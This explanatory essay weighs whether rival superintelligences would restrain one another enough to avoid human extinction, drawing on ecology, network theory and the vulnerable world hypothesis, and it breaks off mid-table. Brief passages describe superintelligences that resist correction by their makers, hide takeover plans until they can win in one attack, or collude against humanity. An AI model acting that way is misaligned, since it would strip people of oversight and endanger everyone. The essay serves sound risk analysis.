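# Whether a World of Many Superintelligences Would Avoid Total Destruction

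## The argument that rival superintelligences would keep each other in check

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including research and strategy. Several companies are trying to build one. People who expect them to succeed disagree about whether humanity would be safer with one superintelligence or several competing ones. Those who prefer several usually argue that the rivals would hold one another back, much as rival states and firms do. It is unclear whether that reasoning still works when the harm is the end of humanity.

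### Terms

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), the scientist Michael Nielsen also requires that such a system be able to act in the physical world. This requirement matters when assessing the risk of destruction, because a system that can only produce text needs people to carry out every step of laboratory work.

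In a multipolar world, several independent actors hold comparable power and none can dictate to the rest. These actors may be AI systems, or the companies and states that direct them. In a unipolar world, one actor or one binding coalition holds decisive power. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this a "singleton", which he defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. That agency could be a world government or a machine. Multipolar worlds also vary widely. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) separates an oligopoly of a few AIs, which game theory can describe, from a world of countless AIs, which economics and evolutionary theory describe better.

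"Total destruction" can mean human extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which the survivors never recover, or an event that destroys the AI systems along with everything else. Nielsen describes a spectrum between extinction and collapse, since a catastrophe that kills most people could lead to war, failed infrastructure and ecological breakdown that kill the rest. A pathogen would not damage computers, but power stations and chip factories would stop without people unless robots could run them. An AI that expects to perish along with humanity therefore has a reason to hold back that an AI expecting to survive does not. In the argument about rivals, extinction and permanent collapse both count as total destruction, whether or not any AI is left running.

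### The advocates

Elon Musk and Sam Altman announced OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit that would make its results public. The journalist Steven Levy interviewed them for *How Elon Musk and Y Combinator Plan to Stop Computers From Taking Over* (2015) and asked whether free AI might also empower a "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that most humans are good and their collective force contains the bad ones, and he thought it likely that "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors" in the same way. He added that if the world had only one hugely powerful AI and it went wrong or fell to Dr. Evil, nothing could counteract it. The blogger Scott Alexander quoted Altman's analogy later that month in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* (2023) reproduces an account of the dinner conversation behind this view, in which the two men preferred a large number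 of independent systems to a few under corporate control.

Altman compared a world with many AIs to a world with one. The first could be much safer than the second and still be quite dangerous, so the comparison alone cannot show that many AIs would be safe. In his analogy, he also assumes that bad actors are a minority and that the majority gets a chance to respond after one of them strikes.

Albert Wenger, a venture investor, prefers many superintelligences too, but he does not need most of them to be good. In *We Need Actually Open AI Now More than Ever* he wrote that the safest number of superintelligences is zero, the least safe is one, and the odds improve as the number rises. He was arguing against Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and against the idea of a secret American project on the model of the Manhattan Project. Wenger's reason at that point resembled Altman's: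 people could use cooperative systems to deal with the trouble that unaligned ones cause. (An AI is aligned when it pursues the goals that its makers or users intend.)

In February 2025 Wenger, in *A Dark Forest of ASIs*, offered a further reason, by analogy with mutually assured destruction between nuclear powers. A superintelligence that considers seizing control would foresee that the others might attack and destroy it. Wenger compares its position with that of the civilisations in the *Three Body Problem* novels, which keep silent because a more advanced civilisation could destroy any that it detects. He expects superintelligences to "stay dark" as well. Each would gather enough resources to pursue its own aims and avoid growing to a size that others would notice. Fear does all the work here, so the restraint could hold even if no system cared about humans. (Hendrycks and his co-authors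 propose a related scheme for states, in which rivals sabotage any bid for AI dominance.)

Wenger's mechanism discourages conspicuous growth, but someone who wants to destroy the world may not need to grow conspicuously if there is a method that needs few resources. He also does not discuss how rivals would be less likely to notice a destructive project if every system hid its activities. He does concede that a group of superintelligences might gang up on humanity. This worry has some historical support, since European powers fought one another for centuries and still divided most of Africa among themselves.

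By August 2026 AI executives were presenting Washington with competing plans, and Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) described the central dispute as whether safety comes from spreading powerful AI or from containing it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued for spreading it, and said in an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) that centralisation worried him more than any of the specific risks that others raise. His essay of 10 August, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, names "balance of power as the foundation of safety". In his example, if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases that deserve to lose, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. Similarly, he argues that one person with a superhuman hacking system could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, the world would find and repair its weak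 points. To guard against existential risk, he wants as many people and businesses as possible to have agents that pursue their own goals and check one another, with several leading laboratories whose models hold different values as a further check.

Zuckerberg's proposal includes equality, but he also says that defenders must always have more power and resources than the bad actors they restrain. Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* quotes an earlier version of this idea, in which governments and institutions with more computing power check bad actors with less, provided that everyone has similar models. More computing power helps in many contests, but it may help very little against a weapon that works before anyone reacts.

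### Scott Alexander's reply

Alexander begins with a parable in which some members of the elite in the 1920s fear that one nation will monopolise the atomic bomb, so they pay physicists to design one that needs no uranium. The physicists come up with a bomb that anyone can make from the engine parts of a Model T car. Its most common fault is that it explodes on the workbench and destroys the whole hemisphere. The elite send the instructions to every household in the world so that no country can monopolise the weapon, and within a week both hemispheres are destroyed. It makes no difference how many households are careful, because one accident can destroy a hemisphere. Altman's good majority can contain a human Dr. Evil because he can harm only part of the world before others respond.

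Alexander also argues that careless developers would finish first. In his example, Dr. Good tests his AI until he trusts it, while Dr. Amoral skips the tests. If Dr. Good publishes his research as he goes, Dr. Amoral can run it at once, so the most careless developer sets the pace for everyone. Alexander also doubts that there would be many comparable AIs. In a "hard takeoff", an AI goes from well below human ability to far above it within weeks, which leaves no time for a balance to form. Finally, asking who will "use" a superintelligence assumes that somebody can control it. Google can correct its maps when they send drivers over a cliff, but a system more powerful than its makers might resist correction. If developers across the industry lose control in this way, there will be no well-behaved majority of the kind Altman counted on.

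Alexander grants that OpenAI's plan makes the most sense if AI progresses slowly and people can adjust the plan along the way. The evidence on speed has since moved somewhat in OpenAI's favour. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* points out that a leader escapes its competitors only if its capability doubles in much less time than the length of its lead. Training a successor model commonly takes three to six months, so a laboratory a few months ahead has time for very few rounds of improvement. However, the essay concludes only tentatively that no leader will escape, and Zuckerberg takes the possibility seriously. Meta's essay says that a self-improving AI might get 100 times more intelligence from each gigawatt of power and so outweigh everyone else combined. He proposes that several laboratories reach that stage at about the same time, while most computing power still serves people's own goals.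 That may happen, but distributing today's models does not guarantee it.

Alexander has since changed part of his view. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026) he is neutral about open-weights models, which anyone can download, run and retrain. He says his earlier objection to OpenAI's openness assumed that leaked algorithms alone could turn any recipient into a leading laboratory, but computing power turned out to matter more than he had thought. He puts the best closed models about six months ahead of the best open ones, and he expects governments to clamp down after the first small AI-assisted attacks, before large ones become feasible. He admits that progress could be too fast for a small attack to come first. He also makes an exception for a superintelligence that plans a takeover, because it would hide its intentions until it could win in a single attack.

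So the revision mostly concerns human criminals with AI tools and doesn't undermine the parable. But Alexander assumes the Model T bomb is possible and gives no evidence for it. Nielsen calls a cheap, easily made technology that could end humanity a "recipe for ruin". He writes that nobody knows of one so far, but he thinks superintelligence could greatly speed up the search for one.

### The argument as three claims

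The advocates' reasoning comes down to three claims about a multipolar world:

1. **The part-whole assumption.** No small part of the world can destroy all of it.
2. **The stopping condition.** Rivals detect and counter every method of total destruction in time.
3. **The restraint condition.** No actor able to cause total destruction chooses to do so or triggers it by accident.

The part-whole assumption, stopping, or restraint would be enough on its own if it held perfectly. If the part-whole assumption is true, no single system or small group can end the world, however hostile it is, so neither stopping nor restraint is needed. A war that drew in most of the great powers at once could still be ruinous, because the assumption covers only small groups. If the assumption is false, the world would still be safe if every attempt to destroy it were stopped, or if no system ever made one.

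Altman and Zuckerberg rely mainly on the stopping condition, and Wenger mainly on restraint. The part-whole assumption usually goes unstated, but the choice of examples reflects it. After a lost lawsuit or a hack of a company, the injured party can recover and others can learn from the mistake. On biological weapons, Zuckerberg supports limiting dangerous materials and developing cures faster. He also says that society should adjust its strategy if harmful examples begin to appear, which is reasonable as long as society can survive the first one.

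Neither condition can hold perfectly. No set of rivals can promise to defeat a method that nobody has invented yet, and no one can vouch for the choices and the laboratory safety of every capable actor. Total destruction then takes two failures together: somebody makes an attempt or has an accident, and the others do not stop it. For one period of time, and at most one attempt,

*risk = (chance of an attempt or accident) × (chance that rivals fail to stop it, if it occurs)*

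Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10 percent chance that an actor attempts an attack and a 10 percent chance that its rivals fail to stop it. Multiplying the two gives a risk of 1 percent, which rises to 10 percent if either the attempt or the rivals' failure is certain. Safety therefore requires attempts to be fairly unlikely and rivals to be fairly likely to stop them, even before accounting for the number of actors and years involved. The chance that rivals fail is also easy to underestimate. An intelligent attacker picks the method its rivals are least able to counter, so their success against ordinary attacks is little evidence that they could stop this one. The two chances can also rise together, because an actor deterred only by the fear of being caught has less reason to hold back when its rivals get worse at detecting attacks.

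Imagine five superintelligences of roughly equal power, A to E, and suppose that A discovers a cheap way to make a pathogen that spreads without symptoms and later kills nearly everyone it infects. For the world to survive without any defence, A must never release the pathogen, never let it escape during a test and never lose the recipe to someone who would use it. B, C, D and E do similar research and may find the same recipe, in which case they must meet the same conditions. If one of the five releases the pathogen, at least one of the others has to notice the outbreak, identify the unfamiliar pathogen, develop a countermeasure and get it to enough of the world's population before the damage is irreparable. Suppose the damage becomes irreparable on day 40. The rivals notice the outbreak on day 15, identify the pathogen by day 20 and need 30 days to make and distribute a treatment. They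 finish on day 50, ten days too late, even though every step of their response worked.

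## Whether a small part of a complex system can destroy all of it

People who rely on the part-whole assumption rarely state it. One exception is the Effective Altruism Forum essay *resilience via fragmented power*, which claims that no small group can dominate or destroy a world in which power is fragmented. The essay attributes existential risk to individuals or small groups having enormous destructive power, and concludes that avoiding concentrated power is the key to AI safety. But a group's share of the world's power doesn't determine how much damage it can do. In Alexander's parable of the Model T bomb, each household had a tiny share of the world's power and could still destroy a hemisphere.

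The assumption could still be true because the world is a large complex system, and such systems often survive losing parts. If complexity itself protected them, nobody would need to examine particular weapons.

### The record of survival

Life has existed for at least 3.5 billion years, despite asteroid impacts, ice ages and the extinction of nearly every species that has ever lived. Economies lose firms every day and keep working. Internet routers fail regularly, yet global outages are rare, as Albert, Jeong and Barabási noted in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000).

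Experiments on bacteria support the same conclusion. Pearl Mizrahi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Structured interactions explain the absence of keystone species in synthetic microcosms*, grew communities from 16 species of marine bacteria on eight different food sources. They then repeated each experiment 16 times, leaving out a different species each time. In 115 of the 128 cases, leaving out a species did not change which others survived. In 11 cases one extra species survived, and in another case two did. Another species died out in only one case.

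However, the same researchers cite an earlier experiment with seven species from maize roots, in which five of the other six disappeared when *Enterobacter cloacae* was left out. So most species are dispensable but a few may not be, and it is hard to tell which without removing them. These experiments test only what happens when a species is absent, not what happens when one gains a new ability to harm the rest.

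In 1955 the ecologist Robert MacArthur argued that a food web is more stable when energy can take more paths through it. A predator with several kinds of prey can switch when one becomes scarce. Many ecologists came to believe that variety and complexity generally make ecosystems stable, which, if true, would come close to supporting the part-whole assumption.

### May's stability criterion

Robert May, a physicist who had turned to ecology, challenged this belief in a 1972 paper. According to *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026), he intended the paper partly as a polemic, and it gave a counterexample in which adding complexity makes a system less stable.

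May started with an ecosystem in equilibrium, where every population stays constant, and asked whether it would return to equilibrium after a small disturbance. If *x_i* is the distance of species *i* from its normal population, then for small disturbances

*rate of change of x_i = −x_i + (sum over the other species j of a_ij × x_j)*

The term −*x_i* represents self-regulation, meaning that each species on its own would return to its normal level. The number *a_ij* is the effect of species *j* on species *i*. May chose these effects at random. Any two species interact with probability *C*, which ecologists call connectance, and the effects average zero, with a typical size (standard deviation) of *σ*.

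In a system of *n* species, each one feels the effects of about *nC* others. Some of these effects push its population up and others push it down, so they partly cancel, and their combined strength grows only with the square root of their number. May made this exact with the eigenvalues of the interaction matrix, which determine how fast each pattern of disturbance grows or shrinks. In a large system these eigenvalues fill a disc of radius *σ*√(*nC*) in the complex plane, and self-regulation shifts the disc one unit to the left. Every disturbance dies out if the whole disc then lies to the left of zero, which requires

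*σ × √(nC) < 1*

With a connectance of 0.1, each of 100 species interacts with about 10 others, and the typical interaction must be weaker than 1/√10, or about 0.32, for the system to be stable. With 1,000 species, each interacts with about 100 others, and the limit falls to 0.1. A large system goes from almost certainly stable to almost certainly unstable as the typical interaction strength rises from slightly below the limit to slightly above it.

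May knew that real ecosystems are not random. He urged ecologists to work out nature's "devious strategies" for staying stable, and suggested that one was to divide a system into modules. In his example, a random system of 12 species with 15 percent connectance was practically never stable. When he divided the species into three separate blocks of four, with 45 percent connectance inside each block, 35 percent of the systems were stable. Modules therefore help, at least against small disturbances.

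The kind of interaction matters even more. In *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, Allesina and Tang (2012) compared webs with different kinds of interaction. They set connectance at 0.1 and the typical interaction at half the strength of self-regulation, and looked for the largest web with at least an even chance of being stable. A random web could have 50 species. A web of predators and prey could have 314, because more prey feed more predators, which reduce the number of prey. A web of competitors, in which each species harms the others, could have only 17. The analogy with AI is loose, but rival superintelligences that suppress one another resemble competitors more than predators and prey.

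Thorne (2026), in *Will a Large Complex System be Stable? Revisited*, explains the advantage of predator–prey webs without using random matrices. He measures the total disturbance as the sum of the squared deviations from equilibrium. In that sum, the predator's gain offsets the prey's loss, and only the imbalance between them can make the disturbance grow. If the combined imbalance is smaller than the weakest self-regulation of any species, the system is stable however strong the individual interactions are. Thorne takes May's result to describe how systems without structure fail as they grow, and he thinks ecologists should now ask which structures let a large system remain stable.

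Researchers don't yet agree on whether complexity makes ecosystems unstable. According to *Interaction strengths in balanced carbon cycles*, most interactions in nature are very weak, and several researchers think the pattern of strong and weak ones removes May's effect. But Allesina and Tang found that weak interactions make predator–prey webs less stable, as does a realistic food-web structure, which lowered the number of species a stable web could have from 314 to 149 in one model. They suggest that the two may offset each other in nature. *No complexity–stability relationship in empirical ecosystems* (Jacquet, Moritz and colleagues, 2016) found no link between complexity and stability in real ecosystems, while other field studies have found positive and negative correlations. This evidence gives equally poor support to the claims that complexity destroys ecosystems and that it protects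 them.

Instability in May's sense is also much milder than destruction. An unstable system moves away from its equilibrium, but it may settle at another one or keep fluctuating. In *Collective dynamical regimes predict invasion success and impacts in microbial communities*, Hu, Barbier and colleagues (2025) built 17 bacterial communities from 20 species each, and 8 of them kept fluctuating. About twice as many species survived in the fluctuating communities as in the stable ones. But newcomers established themselves in 8 of 61 attempts in the fluctuating communities, compared with 1 of 60 in the stable ones. The researchers also added all the original species again every day, so a species could return after dying out, which humanity could not do.

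May's criterion therefore does not directly show whether a small group can end the world, but it does refute the idea that a system becomes safer simply by having more interacting parts. The conference abstract *Stability of large systems* summarises an older result that, under certain assumptions about how interactions weaken as a system grows, larger systems recover better from a disturbance, but changes to the interactions themselves upset them more easily. A powerful new technology is such a change because it alters what the parts can do to one another.

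### Attacks on hubs

Albert and his colleagues studied a different danger, in which a network loses some of its nodes. They simulated two networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one, every node had roughly the same number of links. In the other, new nodes tended to attach to nodes that already had many links, which produced a "scale-free" network with a few heavily connected hubs and many nodes with few links. The physicists then removed nodes, either at random or starting with the most connected.

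The scale-free network shrank slowly as it lost nodes at random, and fell apart only after losing about 75 percent of them. When it lost its hubs first, it broke into small fragments at about 18 percent. Under the same attack, a map of 6,209 independently run networks that made up the Internet broke up after losing about 3 percent, or roughly 190 networks. A sample of 325,729 web pages broke up after losing 6.7 percent.

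The damage began well before the network broke up. Removing the most connected 2.5 percent of the Internet map more than tripled the average distance between the remaining networks, whereas removing 2.5 percent at random had no visible effect. Random failures mostly hit nodes with few connections because most nodes have few. An attacker who knows the map can choose the highly connected ones, so decades of surviving accidents are little evidence of how well a network would survive an attack.

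These exact fractions may be unreliable, because the paper also gives a breaking point of 28 percent for the evenly connected network, even when nodes are removed at random. Standard theory gives 75 percent for a random network with four links per node. *Nature* printed an *Erratum* (2001) to the paper the following January.

*Towards a Theory of Scale-Free Graphs* raises a more basic objection, that a network's few highly connected nodes do not necessarily hold it together. A hub at the edge of the network might serve thousands of customers without carrying anyone else's traffic, and its loss would cut off only those customers. An attacker needs to find nodes that many routes pass through, and some networks have few of these.

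A successful attack of this kind breaks connections but leaves the computers at the other nodes intact, and people can repair the links. If the nodes are cities that need food and fuel from elsewhere, being cut off can kill many of their inhabitants, but some could probably survive on local supplies. To cause extinction, an attacker would have to keep the cities cut off and leave no community able to support itself.

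### Networks that depend on each other

Power stations need communication networks to control them, and communication networks need electricity. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010) describes how one failed power station can shut down communication servers, whose loss shuts down more power stations, until more than half the system has failed.

In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) worked out when such cascades become total. They modeled two random networks of equal size, in which each node depends on one partner in the other network. A node stops working when its partner does, or when it loses contact with the main connected core of its own network. The researchers removed some nodes from the first network and followed the damage back and forth until it stopped.

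Suppose that each node has *k* links on average within its own network, that a fraction *p* of the nodes survives the first blow, and that a fraction *P* of all the original nodes is still working at the end. The chance that none of a node's links leads to the working core is e^(−*kP*). In a single network, a node works if it survived the blow and has at least one link to the core:

*P = p × (1 − e^(−kP))*

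With two interdependent networks, the node needs a link to the core in both, so the factor in brackets appears twice:

*P = p × (1 − e^(−kP))²*

That square makes the collapse sudden. In a single network, the core can shrink gradually to nothing as the damage increases. With two networks, a small core cannot sustain itself because few nodes link to it in both, so the core is either large or practically absent.

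The two interdependent networks collapse when *p*, the fraction of nodes left after the initial removal, falls below 2.4554/*k*, where *k* is the average number of links per node. (The preprint's abstract gives 2.445, but solving the equations gives 2.4554.) The threshold for a single network is 1/*k*. If *k* is four, the interdependent networks collapse once about 39 percent of the nodes have been removed, while a single network lasts until 75 percent have been removed. Just before the interdependent networks collapse, about 31 percent of their original nodes still work, compared with about 54 percent in a single network that has lost the same 39 percent.

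Thirty-nine percent is not a small part of a system, but the threshold depends strongly on the average number of links per node. If that average is 2.5, removing less than 2 percent of the nodes brings down both networks, while a single network would survive the loss of almost 60 percent. Interdependence therefore lets a small failure destroy the whole system when it is already close to its limit, and the system may look healthy until it fails.

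A single network with a few large hubs resists random failure well. In the interdependent model, however, such a network is more fragile than an evenly connected one with the same average number of links, because a hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other and fail along with it.

Engineers can break some of these dependencies. In the model, every node depends on its partner and has no backup, whereas a real hospital may have its own generator and a telephone exchange may have batteries. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) cites research on preventing total collapse by reinforcing some of the nodes. It also cites a study that found that small vulnerable sets of components determine large cascades in power grids. Engineers could reinforce those components first, but attackers could also target them. Backups work best against the failures their designers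 expected. A generator keeps a hospital running during a power cut but doesn't help when a disease infects its staff.

### Cancer, snakes, fungi and cyanobacteria

In the network models, damage comes from removing nodes. A living part of a system can also multiply, so it may start out tiny and become large before it does most of its harm. In several examples from biology, a part that multiplied destroyed the whole, though the whole was a different kind of thing in each.

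A cancer can start from one cell in a body of about 30 trillion. Cancer kills nearly 10 million people a year, often while the tumours are still only a small part of the body's weight. The tumour dies with the patient, but other people survive because human cancers almost never spread from one person to another. Damaged cells can stop dividing or self-destruct, and immune cells destroy some of those that don't. A dangerous cancer descends from cells that got past these defences.

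**The brown tree snake.** Shortly after the Second World War, a few brown tree snakes reached the Pacific island of Guam, probably in military cargo. The native birds had evolved without such a predator, and over the following decades the snakes wiped out 10 of the island's 12 native forest bird species in the wild. The system in this example is the community of forest birds. Two of its species survived on the island, and conservationists saved two others, the Guam rail and the Guam kingfisher, by breeding them in captivity. The forest remains, although it has lost most of the birds that spread its seeds. The snakes also survived, because they could live on lizards and other prey once the birds were gone.

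A chytrid fungus called *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis* infects the skin of frogs and other amphibians, and trade in live animals has helped to spread it between continents. In 2019 the ecologist Ben Scheele and his colleagues linked chytrid fungi to the decline of at least 501 amphibian species, about 6.5 percent of those known, including 90 that are probably extinct. Other biologists later disputed the evidence behind some of these cases. For each species lost, the destruction was total, but amphibians as a group survived. The fungus can kill off a species without dying out itself because it also lives on species that tolerate it. This avoids the limit people sometimes cite when they argue that a disease would die out before it could exterminate its host.

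Cyanobacteria are microbes that developed a form of photosynthesis that releases oxygen. About 2.4 billion years ago, oxygen began to build up in an atmosphere that had contained almost none, and it changed the chemistry of the planet's surface. Oxygen was poisonous to much of the existing life and probably killed many microbes, although the fossil record is too poor to count them. Microbes that could not tolerate oxygen survived in mud and other places it did not reach, while others evolved to use it, including the distant ancestors of every animal. The change took many millions of years, which gave life time to adapt.

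Humanity survives each death from cancer, most amphibian species have survived the fungus, and the biosphere survived oxygen. An optimist could find this reassuring, but the survival of something larger doesn't help if the part that matters is lost. The loss of all humans would still count as total destruction in the argument about rivals, even if the biosphere continued.

Isolation helped in some of these cases. The sea kept the snakes from spreading easily to other islands, just as May's blocks kept disturbances apart. The same sea had protected Guam's birds from snakes for thousands of years, until cargo began to cross it. Cyanobacteria changed the atmosphere, which nearly every organism at the surface shared, so separation between communities gave little protection. Modularity can likewise protect humanity only from attacks that travel along links people can cut.

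### What the world's survival can tell us

Long-lived systems are also a misleading sample of systems in general, because the ones that collapsed are missing from it. A visitor to an old forest, for example, sees only species that were able to live together.

Some ecosystems may be stable because earlier versions of them collapsed. According to *Fragmentation is a diversity ratchet* (2026), the chance that a randomly assembled ecosystem will persist falls exponentially as its diversity rises. New species appear until the system can no longer support them all, and then an avalanche of extinctions continues until the remaining system can persist. *Application of Ecological Network Theory to the Human Microbiome* describes a similar pattern in real and simulated networks, which tend to evolve to the edge of instability and undergo occasional avalanches. A world with several superintelligences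 would be new, so no earlier collapses would have removed its dangerous arrangements, and a collapse that did remove them could also destroy humanity.

The problem is more severe for the world as a whole, because nobody can look back on the destruction of all humans. Everyone who examines the record lives in a civilisation that has survived, and this would be true whether 1 percent or 99 percent of civilisations destroyed themselves before reaching our stage. We therefore cannot tell from past survival alone which of these is the case.

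This doesn't show that the risk was high, but it does mean that better evidence comes from systems whose destruction would leave someone to record it, such as islands, lakes, species and laboratory communities. That evidence is mixed. Guam lost most of its forest birds, and Lake Victoria lost many of its native fish after people introduced the Nile perch. But Pearl Mizrahi and her colleagues recorded every result, including the cases in which nothing happened, and found very few knock-on effects. Ecologists have more reason to write about disasters than about islands where a new species did no harm, so we can't judge from famous disasters how common such disasters are.

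Nature's record has another weakness as evidence about deliberate attacks, which *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) illustrates with ice-nine. (The vulnerable world hypothesis is Bostrom's idea that at some level of technology, civilisation will very likely be devastated unless policing and global governance become much stronger.) In Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*, ice-nine is a form of ice that freezes any water it touches, so a single crystal can freeze the oceans. One reassuring argument is that such a substance must be impossible, because if it could form easily, it would have formed by chance at some point in billions of years and frozen the oceans, and we would not be here.

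Nielsen finds this reasonable in some respects, but he points out that water molecules can be arranged in an enormous number of ways and that only a tiny fraction of them have arisen by chance. Someone who understood water well would go straight to the arrangements most likely to work instead of searching at random.

A rough calculation suggests that only a tiny fraction of possible DNA sequences may have arisen by chance. A stretch of DNA 100 letters long has 4^100 possible sequences, or about 10^60. If 10^30 microbes had each produced a new sequence every hour for four billion years, they would have produced fewer than 10^44 sequences, which is less than one in every 10^16 of those possible.

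The calculation leaves out natural selection, which is much more efficient than chance because it builds on whatever already works. But selection favours organisms that leave many descendants, and killing every possible host is seldom a good way to do that. A huge number of organisms have therefore been selected for their ability to survive and spread, but there has been little selection for destroying everything, which a person or an AI could make their goal.

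Nuclear weapons show the difference between the two kinds of search. About two billion years ago, uranium ore at Oklo in what is now Gabon sustained a slow nuclear reaction, but geologists know of no natural nuclear explosion on Earth. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in late 1938 and tested a bomb in July 1945.

Nielsen also describes an imaginary planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium grains, each protected by a thin layer of magnesium oxide. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants might never have seen one. But burning magnesium is hot enough to take oxygen from carbon dioxide, and a person with a little oxygen and a strong spark could start a fire that spread across the planet. The inhabitants could have an excellent safety record until someone learned enough chemistry to start such a fire. The example shows only that such a world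 is physically conceivable. Earth may have no equivalent of the magnesium sand, and a directed search cannot find a method that the laws of nature rule out.

Nielsen treats the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. Complexity theory cannot settle the question. It shows that having many interacting parts does not guarantee a system's safety, and that a small failure or a small growing population can bring down some systems, but it does not show that human civilisation is one of them. Humans live on every continent, and they can cut links, build backups and change their behaviour in ways that frogs and power stations cannot. To kill them all, a small group would need something that reaches nearly everyone before the survivors can adapt, probably by multiplying or by spreading through something that everyone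 shares. Whether anything like that is possible depends on physics, biology and engineering.

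## Which means of destruction might let a few actors destroy the whole

Making an atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are so difficult to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. The physicist Leo Szilard could not have known this when he thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933. In a thought experiment called "easy nukes", from *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

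In Bostrom's story, Szilard cannot persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and anyone he tells might leak the secret. If the American government bans nuclear physics, the researchers it dismisses will guess at the reason, and scientists abroad will make the same discovery. Confiscating the ingredients does little, because glass and metal are everywhere. In the optimistic version, extortionists, nihilists and curious people blow up many cities before governments regain control through constant surveillance and on-the-spot executions. In the pessimistic version, nuclear civil wars continue until nobody can build a bomb, and the danger returns once people relearn how to make glass and electricity.

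### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

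- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- No reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few of them would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

A multipolar world lacks reliable global coordination almost by definition, because rivals that could hold one another to agreements on vital matters would in effect be a singleton.

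Bostrom's definition of "devastation" includes the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. His hypothesis can therefore be true even if nobody can end humanity. He also describes a stricter version, much closer to total destruction, that covers only extinction and the permanent loss of humanity's potential.

Bostrom distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability, which bear differently on the part-whole assumption. "Easy nukes" illustrates Type-1, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the few people who want destruction can cause it. The more damage a single incident does, the harder the technology can be to use and still pose this threat. Bostrom imagines five semi-skilled people working for a year to make a weapon. If they produce one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most of the world's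 cities would probably survive even though such bombs exist. If they produce a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, he expects civilisation to last only a few years.

The part-whole assumption, that a few actors can destroy only part of the world, could hold even if nuclear weapons were easy to make. Hundreds of people might each destroy a city, and the losses would add up, but no single bomber would end civilisation. The assumption would fail if a team of five could make a pathogen that killed everyone.

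In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have a reason to do it. Bostrom's example is a Cold War in which missile submarines are easy to track, so whichever side strikes first might escape retaliation. A Type-2b vulnerability requires no powerful actor. If the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, ordinary driving and farming by nearly everyone might warm the world by 15 or 20 °C. Such a case is compatible with the part-whole assumption, which concerns only small groups.

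In a Type-0 case, destruction is accidental: even well-coordinated people go ahead with a technology because they expect it to do more good than harm, unaware of a hidden danger. In Bostrom's example, a single careful laboratory with good intentions could destroy the planet by running a physics experiment that converts ordinary matter into "strange matter."

### Recipes for ruin

Nielsen's "recipe for ruin" resembles a Type-1 vulnerability, and some of his arguments make easy nukes seem less fanciful. He calculates that a one-kiloton explosion releases about as much energy as $50,000 worth of wholesale electricity. So the energy is cheap enough, and most people can't get nuclear weapons because suitable uranium and plutonium are scarce.

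He imagines a planet with magnesium sand, where one fire could spread across the whole surface, though he has not done the detailed calculations. The planet obeys the same laws of physics as Earth, but the material on its ground makes it vulnerable. He concludes that whether a recipe for ruin exists depends on the state of the world as well as on physical law. For example, a pathogen that devastates one population may do little in another that already has immunity.

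Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, asks how vulnerable the world is rather than whether it is vulnerable. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous suffering but could not threaten humanity with extinction. By 1960 they plausibly could, though it took a sizeable fraction of the world's resources. He thinks bioengineering has now plausibly put world-changing destruction within reach of smaller actors at much lower cost. The part-whole assumption is also better treated as a matter of degree, which depends on what share of the world's resources an attacker needs and how fast that share is falling.

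In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), Nielsen left open whether there is a trivially easy way to end humanity that people are too ignorant to find. By 2026 he considered it "very likely" that a superintelligence would find such methods. He has no example of one, and he admits that people's intuitions about this depend heavily on their training.

Bostrom writes that if the urn contains a black ball, continued research will eventually reach it. Nielsen argues that there are so many possible designs that nobody will ever invent most of them, which weakens Bostrom's analogy. A black ball could stay in the urn forever, unless someone understands enough to look for it.

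### Six candidates

Most of the discussion concerns four dangers. Nuclear winter is the cooling that would follow if smoke from burning cities blocked sunlight. Mirror bacteria would consist of mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Atmospheric ignition is a nuclear reaction that spreads through the air. Vacuum decay is a collapse of empty space into a state of lower energy.

| Method | Smallest group that might start it | How the damage spreads | Probable survivors | Evidence |
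|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war and nuclear winter | One or two nuclear states | Soot reduces sunlight and harvests worldwide | Billions of people; AI systems that still have power and repairs | Tested weapons, but disputed models of fire and soot |
| Engineered pandemic | A skilled team, perhaps smaller with AI help | Infection from person to person | Isolated or resistant people; computers until maintenance fails | Many natural epidemics, none close to killing everyone |
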